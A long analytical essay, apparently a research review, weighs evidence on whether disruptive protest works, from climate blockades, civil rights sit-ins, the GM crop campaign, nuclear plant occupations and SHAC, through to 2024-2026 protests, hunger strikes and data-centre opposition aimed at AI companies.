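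The evidence from reader comments is less favourable. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that comments about Fridays for Future at a right-leaning outlet became markedly more hostile after Last Generation began its disruptive protests, while those at a left-leaning outlet did not change. As articles about Last Generation accumulated over the years, left-leaning comments also became less favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future would have predicted. People who comment on news articles are not typical of the public, and they may have changed for reasons unrelated to the blockades. Still, these results suggest that a moderate group can lose goodwill over time when a disruptive group campaigns for the same cause, even if it gains in the short term.

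Last Generation has since renamed itself "New Generation". Climate Matters' *Study of the month* gives this as an example of changing strategy to return attention to the issue, and advises activists to check regularly whether the public still tolerates their tactics.

### Tougher laws and longer sentences

Disruption can also backfire by making protest harder for everyone. After Insulate Britain's motorway blockades, the home secretary, Priti Patel, announced plans for higher maximum penalties (Sattar 2021). Parliament later passed tougher protest laws, and ministers cited Just Stop Oil in arguing for them. According to police statistics, officers used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison.

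In February 2022, before Just Stop Oil became known, 63% of poll respondents supported proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. Berglund and colleagues treat this as a sign that the group didn't create the demand for a crackdown. But Insulate Britain had blocked motorways only months earlier, so disruptive protest in general may still have encouraged that demand.

People's views also depended on whether the question named the group. In 2023, only 29% thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. A year later, when pollsters asked about the sentences Just Stop Oil's members had received, a majority approved. A group that becomes widely disliked may therefore lose the leniency people would show an unnamed protester.

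Dana Fisher, a sociologist who studies climate activism, told Grist that governments repress activists when their activism "is starting to resonate and work". That may be true of some movements, but governments also have reason to punish a group that is just unpopular and inconvenient, so harsh sentences are poor evidence of success. The laws will outlast the campaign that provoked them and will also apply to anyone who blocks a British road over AI.

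### What fifty studies found

*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 recent studies and sorts their results by strength of evidence.

| Strength of evidence | Outcomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Public opinion and media coverage | More online searches and concern about the climate after protests |
| Moderate | Politicians' statements, voting and pressure on companies | A gain of 2 to 2.5 points for the German Greens in areas with Fridays for Future protests |
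| Suggestive | Policy and emissions | The British insulation scheme, and lower air pollution decades after the 1970 Earth Day |

The evidence is strongest for the outcomes furthest from a change in the law. Most of the studies in the review measured intermediate results such as public opinion, and very few checked whether these lasted. The review mainly covered studies of Western Europe and the United States.

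According to Commons Library's summary, disruptive protests rarely reduced public support for climate policy. This is useful evidence against a general backfire effect. But "climate activism" covers many tactics, and most of the studies were of protests and marches, according to Vote Earth Now. The German voting result, for example, came from school strikes, so it doesn't show that roadblocks would have the same effect. The review also found that lawful actions received more favourable coverage than illegal ones.

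Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar (2024) studied British news in *The power of protest in the media* and found that protests against industry got more coverage than those against other targets, while protests that targeted the public got more favourable coverage. A blockade of an AI company might therefore attract coverage that isn't favourable.

Laura Thomas-Walters, one of the reviewers, is an activist with Extinction Rebellion. Much of the British polling comes from Social Change Lab, whose founder worked with the same group. Social Change Lab was able to run a poll just before the M25 protests because it knew the dates in advance. It registered its plan beforehand, published its data, and reported results that were awkward for protesters, including the possible polarisation. Readers can check its calculations, but researchers with other sympathies might have asked different questions.

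### A public that already agreed

British climate protesters rarely had to persuade people that climate change was a real problem. In 2023, 82% of the public considered it an important issue, as did 74% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019. Protests have little room to shift such settled opinions in either direction, so the fact that they didn't backfire in British polls may be weak evidence about a newer cause.

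The evidence on less sympathetic audiences conflicts. The German survey found that concern rose most where it had been low, but there were weak signs in the M25 poll that sceptics became slightly more hostile. Perhaps a march can win over people who have given little thought to a cause, while a roadblock irritates those who already reject it.

One reader of Social Change Lab's M25 study inferred that radical campaigns can force action on issues that already have public support, but may be counterproductive on those that don't. James Özden replied that on many less popular issues, most people have no real view, and disruption makes them form one. AI seems to be one of those issues.

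A blockade would have to become prominent before it could change national opinion. Just Stop Oil went from obscurity to 63% recognition in under three weeks, though some respondents may have exaggerated. A blockade of an AI company that gets a few local news reports is unlikely to have an effect that any poll could detect.

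## Past campaigns against technologies and companies

Polls measure what people think, but campaigners usually want a company or government to change what it does. Past campaigns are better evidence of whether protest achieves this, because we know which targets gave in. However, campaigners did not choose their tactics at random, and most victories had several causes.

### Nonviolent and armed uprisings

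The most famous comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede from a country. It reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that this is because ordinary people join nonviolent campaigns more readily, and because a government that attacks unarmed people often loses support.

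The nonviolent campaigns used blockades, marches, strikes and boycotts, and the success rates aren't broken down by tactic. Stephan and Chenoweth also left out social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, which had more in common with AI protest than a revolution does.

In a Belfer Center interview, Chenoweth applies the argument to corporations, which also rely on many people to maintain the status quo. An AI developer relies on its engineers, suppliers and customers in this way, but the protesters who sit outside its offices rarely belong to any of these groups.

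Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) put their success rate at 51% for 1900 to 2015, but at only 30% for the first half of the 2010s. Violent campaigns did worse, at 12%.

Chenoweth and Schock (2017) compared the 106 nonviolent campaigns in the same data to see whether an armed group active at the same time helps or hurts a nonviolent campaign (*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*).

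| Armed group active at the same time | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Within the movement | 29 | 41% |
| Elsewhere in the country | 19 | 53% |

Campaigns with an armed group succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for those without one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Campaigns with an armed group were also smaller, with about 50,000 participants at their peak compared with 100,000 for the others, after allowing for each country's population. Since large campaigns succeed more often, armed groups may do harm by frightening people away. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because campaigns that fail to attract a crowd may be more likely to produce an armed wing. In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce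 the chance of success, while the effects of unarmed violence such as rioting are less clear.

The main evidence that radicals help is Herbert Haines's finding that moderate civil rights groups received more money from white donors as black radicalism grew. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines also argues that the radicals made the mainstream organisations more successful. Chenoweth and Schock object that donations are only a means to an end, and a review in *Southern Changes* questions how Haines chose which organisations to include. The laws he discusses met demands that the moderates had made for years, so officials may have chosen the moderates over the radicals, or the moderates may have been about to win anyway. Riots accompanied the radicalism of the late 1960s, so his evidence doesn't isolate the effect of nonviolent disruption.

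### What it costs a company to hold out

In 1960, black students across the American South targeted businesses directly by sitting down at whites-only lunch counters and refusing to leave. Across 334 southern cities, lunch counters were much more likely to integrate where students had held a sit-in, even after allowing for the local conditions that made sit-ins more likely. Sit-ins in nearby cities also helped. This is some of the best evidence that disruption can change what companies do, because it includes cities where nobody protested as well as the famous successes.

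Joseph Luders, a political scientist, has tried to explain why some targets of the civil rights movement gave way and others didn't. In a chapter on how local campaigns won concessions despite hostile white opinion, Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, compares two costs. The disruption cost is what the protest costs the target, for example in lost sales. The concession cost is what the target expects to lose by agreeing to the demand, for example if white customers go elsewhere. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses he predicts:

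| Cost of disruption | Cost of conceding | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Follows local custom |
| High | Low | Concedes |
| Low | High | Resists firmly |
| High | High | Wavers between small concessions, negotiation and repression |

The manager of the Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, where the sit-ins began, said the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and profits in 1960 had fallen by half. The store eventually agreed to integrate. Protesters in Birmingham also made segregation too expensive for Sidney Smyer, a property tycoon who led white business owners towards a settlement in 1963. He insisted afterwards that he was "still a segregationist", according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

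A store that integrated its lunch counter could go on selling lunch, but an AI developer that stopped building more capable AI would give up the main thing its investors are paying for. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a blockade costs a company $200,000 a day in lost work and security, and that abandoning its next model would cost $10 billion. The protesters would need to block the building every day for about 137 years before the blockade cost the company more than conceding. Luders's comparison therefore predicts that the company will resist.

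Campaigners could improve their chances by asking companies to give up less. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to drop Project Maven, a single military contract that was a tiny part of its business. A company would also give up less by promising to pause if every rival does the same than by pausing alone. Agreeing to outside safety tests or a delayed release would be a smaller sacrifice still, though it would also achieve less.

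Protesters can also obstruct a company to influence the government. Most civil rights protests targeted local businesses, but Andrews and Gaby (2015) argue in *Local Protest and Federal Policy* that these protests influenced President Kennedy's decision in 1963 to pursue major civil rights legislation. A blockade of an AI company might likewise matter because it creates a problem that politicians want to solve. But Kennedy faced protests in many cities at once, while a government can easily leave a few arrests in San Francisco to the local courts.

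Turner and De Fazio point out that people don't always respond to costs as Luders expects. They studied William Craig, the minister responsible for policing in Northern Ireland during the civil rights protests of 1968. Craig stood to lose a lot whether he gave in or resisted, so by Luders's theory he should have wavered. But he resisted throughout, lost his post, and went on opposing the movement for years. An AI executive who believes that the technology will cure diseases, or that a less careful rival would build it first, might hold out just as stubbornly. An executive who privately fears the technology might give in sooner than Luders would expect.

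### Protests and share prices

Shareholders are another possible source of pressure. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) examined 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For each one, they compared the company's share price, from 20 days before the protest to five days after, with the price expected from its past performance and the wider market. On average, the shares did about 1% worse than expected.

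This figure includes protests that coincided with other news about the company, such as a merger or an earnings report. Without those, the average shortfall was 0.4% and of borderline statistical significance. Shares did about 4 percentage points worse after protests about labour and 5.6 points worse after protests about consumer issues than after comparable protests on other subjects. The number of protesters made no detectable difference, but each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points.

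These results are not very encouraging for people who protest about extinction. Investors seem to worry when a company's own workers or customers are unhappy, and these protesters are usually neither. King and Soule also found that companies suffered less if they had already received a lot of press coverage, as the big AI developers have, perhaps because investors had little left to learn about them. Protesters could still affect the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has public shareholders. But King and Soule measured investors' reactions, not concessions, so their study doesn't show whether a small fall would change what the company builds.

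### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is probably the most encouraging example for opponents of AI. In the late 1990s, European protesters helped halt a new and very profitable technology that had caused no disaster. Charlie Harrison compared the cases of GM crops and AI in 2023, after 70 to 80 hours of research on GM crops and a survey of six historians. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

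Most of the public had barely heard of GM organisms, although environmental groups had questioned their safety since the 1980s. Then, in March 1996, GM crops arrived in Europe during a food scare in Britain over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. News coverage of GM crops grew and became more hostile, although neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

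Campaigners dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Activists blocked ships carrying GM produce, while Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM produce. Harrison found no protest in this period with tens of thousands of participants, which suggests that a campaign doesn't need huge crowds.

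Activists also destroyed crops in experimental fields, often secretly and at night. Destroying crops is more extreme than a blockade, though not necessarily violent. Juries were sometimes sympathetic. In 2000, a Norwich jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they had cut down a field of GM maize.

In 1997, several European countries banned GM crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains followed within about a year. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM products, which created an unofficial EU moratorium that lasted several years. By 2018, Europe grew GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

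The protesters had several advantages besides their tactics. BSE had made people suspicious of official assurances about food. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, so supermarkets could drop them with little loss, as Luders's comparison would predict. Green parties were in government in several countries, and a few national governments could block a decision for the whole EU. The campaign also included farmers, consumer groups and religious groups.

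It is hard to say how much the disruption contributed. The best evidence for a direct effect concerns field trials, which fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Destroying crops made trials more expensive, and protecting one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. But companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer expect to sell. Protest probably made a real difference, but circumstances were already turning against the industry, and nobody has shown that leaflets and lobbying alone would have failed.

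In an Apollo Surveys poll of 120 experts on protest, strategic use of nonviolent disruption ranked among the most important factors a protest group can control. However, the word "strategic" makes the question easy to agree with, because it excludes badly chosen disruption. The experts thought disruption worked better for causes that already had broad support. About two thirds also said that a sympathetic government was at least quite important, and 64% said the same of public opinion.

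Harrison concluded that protesters might win a pause in AI development but probably not soon, mainly because they had no allies in power. He doubted that pressure on AI companies would work as it had on supermarkets, since AI has too many uses to boycott and the companies were not relying on short-term profits. He advised against sabotaging the supply of computer chips and was unsure about disruption. AI campaigners could lose sympathisers inside the companies they obstruct, a risk that opponents of GM crops did not face with Monsanto.

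### Nuclear power stations

In February 1975, people from the villages around Wyhl, a wine-growing area in south-west Germany, occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station. Police cleared them out within days. About 28,000 people then demonstrated, many of them broke through to the site, and protesters stayed there for months. Work stopped while courts and politicians argued about the plant. A court ruled against it in 1977 because of doubts about reactor safety. A higher court reversed that decision in 1982, but the state government had lost interest by then, and the plant was never built.

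American activists formed the Clamshell Alliance in 1976 to stop a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and took Wyhl as a model. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 of them occupied the site. Police arrested 1,414, and the state held many of them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The arrests were front-page news and inspired similar groups around the country. But construction continued, and one of the two planned reactors began commercial operation in 1990.

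The Seabrook protesters got some of what they wanted, as the plant's owners cancelled the second reactor in 1984 and the main owner went bankrupt in 1988. But high interest rates, weak demand for electricity and new safety rules were ruining nuclear projects across the United States, including many that protesters had never occupied. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania did more than any blockade to bring about those rules.

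Both campaigns had determined local supporters, so local feeling doesn't explain the difference. In 1986, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He offered another explanation, based on how open each political system was to new demands and how capable each government was of carrying out its plans.

| Country | Open to opponents? | Able to carry out its plans? | What happened |
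|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Parties took up the issue, and policy changed |
| United States | Yes | Less so | Hearings and lawsuits caused long delays |
| West Germany | No | Less so | Protesters turned to occupations, and courts caused delays |
| France | No | Yes | Protesters turned to confrontation, and the government built the plants anyway |

On this account, the political system influences both the tactics and the result. Swedish campaigners could work through parties and a referendum, while French and German campaigners occupied sites because officials wouldn't listen. Occupations did well in Germany, where courts and state governments could delay a plant, and badly in France, where they couldn't. We would therefore learn little about occupations in general by counting victories and defeats.

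The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, supports this view. The local lighting company finished building it but never sold power from it. Protesters helped shift the public argument from the need for energy to safety in an emergency, especially after Three Mile Island. But the decisive obstacle was a lawful refusal by the county, which declared that it couldn't evacuate residents safely and wouldn't take part in an emergency plan. In 1989 the company agreed to abandon the plant. Massachusetts tried the same approach at Seabrook, near its border, but federal regulators changed their rules and licensed the reactor.

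Wyhl is still a strong example of a successful occupation, because the occupation physically stopped the work until slower institutions could act. An AI developer would be harder to stop this way, because it can train a model in whichever data centre is free, while a power station is tied to its site. Opponents of a particular data centre are more like the Wyhl farmers, and they too can appeal to local courts and councils.

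### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. Like an AI developer, it could not meet its opponents' demands without abandoning its main business. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff mistreating beagles, and two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company.

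SHAC's innovation was to pressure the businesses that Huntingdon depended on. A bank, insurer or courier that dropped Huntingdon lost only one customer, while one that kept it could face severe disruption from SHAC. Many gave way. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its lending, and commercial insurers refused to cover Huntingdon. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company just before trading was due to begin.

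Some of this pressure was lawful, such as demonstrations and letters, but much of it was not. Activists sent hoax bombs, damaged property and falsely accused employees of child abuse. In 2001 masked attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. Suppliers who withdrew may have feared for their staff, so we can't infer from their decisions what nonviolent pressure would have achieved. Huntingdon's record also made it an unattractive client, and its shares had already collapsed after the documentary.

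The British government decided that the company had to survive. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the government insured it when nobody else would. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to interfere with contracts to harm an animal research organisation, and the United States passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006. An American jury convicted six activists that year, and in 2009 a British court sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC closed in 2014. Huntingdon kept operating and became part of a larger company the following year.

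SHAC came closer to destroying its target than almost any other campaign against a company, but it failed. Pressure on suppliers can work where a direct blockade would not, but a government that values an industry can replace the suppliers, and governments value AI at least as highly as drug testing. Supplier pressure would also be harder to use against AI developers, because they are among the biggest customers of the firms that sell them chips and computing power, and those firms would lose a lot of revenue by dropping them.

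### A balloon flight in Sweden

Opponents of solar geoengineering won one campaign without obstructing anyone. Harvard University researchers wanted to study this proposed method of cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would eventually have released a small quantity of particles from a balloon. They planned a first flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing anything.

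In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, wrote a joint letter of objection with Swedish environmental groups. They argued that the technology was dangerous and that nobody had consulted the people living there. Within weeks, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, called off the flight, and the project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted the public. Harvard announced in 2024 that the experiment would not go ahead.

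A letter was enough because the Space Corporation had little to lose by conceding. It gave up one small contract, and no company's income depended on the flight. The project also had an advisory committee to consider such objections. The researchers had critics among other scientists and might have struggled anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the letter stopped the Swedish flight. An AI developer would give up far more by conceding. Even so, opponents may not need to disrupt anything if they can find a project partner with little at stake early enough.

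### Why famous victories mislead

Harrison also looked more briefly at protests against several other technologies, including nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He wanted to know whether societies had ever refused a technology that powerful companies or governments wanted, and the GM moratorium shows that they have.

These cases differ from AI in several ways. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs from 1987, after scientists had discovered the ozone hole and as manufacturers were developing substitutes, which made agreement much easier. European governments could refuse GM crops without worrying that another country would gain a military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer match for the rivalry between countries over AI, and the states that rely on them have kept them despite enormous protests.

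A list of refused technologies shows that refusal is possible, but not how often protest causes it. People write histories of campaigns that won or failed spectacularly. Suppose activists carry out 1,000 blockades and 20 succeed, a success rate of 2%. If historians write about 15 of the successes and 15 of the failures, someone who relied on those histories would think that half of all blockades succeed.

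This problem, called selection on success, affects even careful research. Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their data may overrepresent successful campaigns, because movements that a government crushes at the start often leave no record. They asked experts to suggest failed campaigns they had missed, but this helps only if the experts had heard of them. King and Soule could study only protests that a national newspaper had reported. Harrison chose to study GM crops partly because the protesters had won.

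Lawful campaigns that fail also tend to be forgotten, perhaps more often than disruptive ones, because a failed petition doesn't lead to the arrests and court case that a failed blockade does. The history of protest may therefore exaggerate how well both tactics work, without showing which works better.

Researchers can avoid the problem by listing campaigns before they find out how each one ended. William Gamson did this for American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, choosing 53 at random from a much longer list. He found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was pursuing the same interests. Groups willing to use strikes, boycotts or force tended to do better than groups that weren't. But few groups used any one of these tactics, and stronger groups may have been more willing to use them. Nobody seems to have made a similar list of protests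 against technologies.

### Stopping a technology and reducing risk

A campaign can also succeed without making the world safer. Most scientists consider the GM foods on the market as safe to eat as conventional ones. When a reader of Harrison's study called Europe's restrictions a mistake, Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, so a country that closes reactors and burns more coal harms its people's health as well as the climate. Supporters of geoengineering research fear that without small experiments, a desperate government might use the technique without understanding it. Their opponents reply that research would make its use more likely.

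Another reader suggested separating a movement's goals from its methods, since a group can be wrong about a technology and still be good at politics. That is sensible when choosing tactics, but mistaken campaigns also show that activists can misjudge a danger. The people who destroyed GM crops were often as sure of the danger as Stop AI is now. Harrison replied that AI protests include people who work in AI, whereas farmers and environmental groups led the campaign against GM crops. He thought AI protests were more like the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb and wanted to warn the public about it.

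## What protests against AI companies have done so far

The movement against advanced AI is much younger than the campaigns against nuclear power or GM crops. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 and staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune. Stop AI followed in 2024. Neither group seems to have drawn more than a few hundred people to a protest, so any effect on national opinion is probably too small for polls to detect. But protesters have made specific demands of individual companies, so we can check what those companies did next.

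### Blockades and sit-ins

Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices between October 2024 and February 2025. Before chaining the front door on 22 February, the group said at least six people would risk arrest. Police arrested three, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters' removal, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, but made no other visible response. The company did not reply when KQED asked for comment that December.

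The court case brought the group more publicity. In November 2025 a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national headlines. Guido Reichstadter credited the blockades, and he was right in the sense that there would have been no trial without them. But the court quashed the subpoena in December, and at that point the group had not obtained Altman's testimony.

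Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. The group said it would be the first time in history that a jury of "normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. The press showed little interest at first, and only one news outlet came when about 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice, as the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday.

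Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour charges. According to NDTV, David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, said the jurors had rejected her necessity defence. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans" and had surprised her, given Russell's evidence.

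The verdict is stronger evidence against Stop AI's legal strategy than against its view of AI. A defendant who pleads necessity must generally show that there was an emergency, that there was no reasonable legal alternative, and that breaking the law could be expected to prevent the harm. A juror could find Russell persuasive and still doubt that sitting in front of a closed office on a Saturday would prevent human extinction.

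Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of "first amendment issues". For the remaining convictions, the judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and imposed fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge.

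Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August 2026, almost 18 months after the blockade, and this drew much wider coverage than the start of her trial. NDTV reported it in India, and the American news programme Democracy Now! said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI. (She may have been the first to serve a sentence, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail awaiting trial.) Her punishment brought attention to her message and to her opponents' views. NDTV explained what she feared and quoted her appeal to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "regain your humanity", but it also quoted the district attorney's argument that protesters can't put public safety at risk to advance a cause.

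The group tentatively plans to turn from company executives to City Hall. Kaufmyn hopes to begin with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew when she was a labour organiser at the college. Gazetteer SF observed that Stop AI had struggled to attract support in San Francisco even as anger about AI grew.

Larger organisations have also begun to use sit-ins. On 10 August 2026, students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office after attending a training session on campus organising. The session was hosted by the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America, and QuitGPT, which promotes a boycott of ChatGPT. Common Dreams reports that more than 30 students took part and held the lobby for about two hours before police made arrests. These organisations can recruit on many campuses, which gives them far more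 potential protesters than Stop AI has. But the students were not asking for a pause in AI development, so meeting their demands might not slow it at all.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025, Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic to demand that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to its development. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not responded by then.

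Amodei was never likely to accept the last demand, but a meeting would have taken him perhaps an hour. By Luders's reasoning, Amodei should have been willing to grant such a small request. However, rewarding one hunger strike might have encouraged more, and meeting Reichstadter could have looked like an admission that he had a point. The strike made headlines but did not persuade the company.

Michaël Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind the same month, and it did not lead to a public promise either. Demis Hassabis's later remark about a collective pause came closest to a concession, but there is no evidence that the fast prompted it. The hunger strike may have helped Trazzi become known as an organiser, since he went on to lead Stop the AI Race, though he might have started that campaign without it.

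### Marches, rallies and a letter from employees

Lawful protests in 2026 were larger than the blockades, but still small.

| Date (2026) | City | People | Where they went | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Chief executives publicly support a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Dozens to nearly 200 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Each company promises to pause if the others do |
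| July | San Francisco | About 400 | Three AI developers | The same conditional pause |
| 21 November | London | Hundreds | Downing Street | Tighter regulation and a pause |

Reports of the size of the March protest vary. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, while Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the total at nearly 200. Transformer wrote that everyone there could have fitted comfortably into a couple of subway cars. Even on the higher figure, turnout at Stop the AI Race roughly doubled by July, though from a low base.

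In February, marchers in London walked through King's Cross to the offices of AI companies, and in November they marched to the Prime Minister's office. This change in destination was clearer than any change in their numbers. Stop AI had made a similar shift towards government in San Francisco. Some protesters still targeted companies in November, and picketed or blocked Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its share sale.

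News reports of the November march explained its purpose quite well. Anews reported the organisers' demand for a halt and quoted placards such as "Just don't build AGI". In Yeni Şafak, a marcher named Chris called for an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people could do it safely, and acknowledged that his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". Reporters covering Just Stop Oil often left out what the protesters wanted, so this coverage is encouraging for lawful marches. But both outlets are Turkish, and two articles are weak evidence of how the British press treats such protests.

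Employees of AI companies applied a different kind of pressure. In July 2026 they published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories signed it, according to NDTV, and warned that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, says that the signatories wanted international coordination to slow development. (Khan gives their number as more than 13,000, which may be a typing error.)

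The letter didn't obstruct anyone, but its signatories could refuse to work, and that same power had given Google's employees leverage over Project Maven. Signing a letter is only a mild threat to resign, though, and a researcher who signs may not intend to leave.

### Opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have won more tangible victories than people protesting about extinction risk. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) lists planning refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh, where councillors rejected a scheme that the city's planners had recommended. The British government withdrew permission it had given for a data centre in Buckinghamshire. Farmers in Kentucky refused to sell their land to developers.

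Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres, reported in 2025 that $18 billion of American projects had failed and $46 billion had run late amid local resistance. It put the total for the second quarter of 2025 alone at $98 billion. These figures show how widespread the resistance is, but they don't measure its effect, because projects also stall for lack of electricity or money. Even the Contentious Politics of AI Network, which clearly sympathises with the campaigners, attributes delays only "in part" to local opposition. Developers may also eventually open a delayed data centre or build it elsewhere.

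The planning system helps residents because someone has to decide whether each project goes ahead. Residents can object, sign a petition or speak at a council meeting, and councillors who ignore them may lose their seats. Nobody has to approve a training run in the same way. San Francisco's supervisors could refuse permission for a building, but they don't get a vote on the software OpenAI develops inside it.

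The opposition has also influenced state governments and companies. The governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension of tax incentives for new data centres. Anthropic promised to cover the additional energy costs from its data centres, and most of the large technology companies then signed a similar pledge. These promises are among the clearest signs of AI developers responding to public anger. But they concern money, and they might even speed up construction by addressing one of the residents' main complaints.

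Strikes have worked against other uses of AI. About 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York in early 2026, with AI as one of several issues, and won contracts that included AI safeguards for the first time. The strike was lawful, the hospitals needed the nurses' labour, and they could meet the demand and still carry on their main business. Artists in Britain won without such disruption when the government retreated from a plan to make it easier for AI companies to use copyrighted work, after about 97% of responses to a public consultation had rejected it.

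These successes fit Luders's cost comparison, because rejecting one building or adding a clause to a contract is a relatively small concession for the people in charge. The same tactics may fail for Stop AI, which asks for far more.

### Threats against OpenAI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Two other events have affected the movement's reputation, though neither was a disruptive protest. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Fortune, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people".

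Stop AI said the next day that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI companies' employees. Fortune identified the member as Matthew Hall and reported that Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner on the day of the lockdown, but only because he had missed a hearing about the earlier protests. He then disappeared, so no court has tested the allegations about threats or the assault.

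Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter the previous year, but Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group when he spoke outside City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial. A small, loosely organised group may struggle to show outsiders who belongs to it.

In the second event, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the building. Nobody was hurt at either place.

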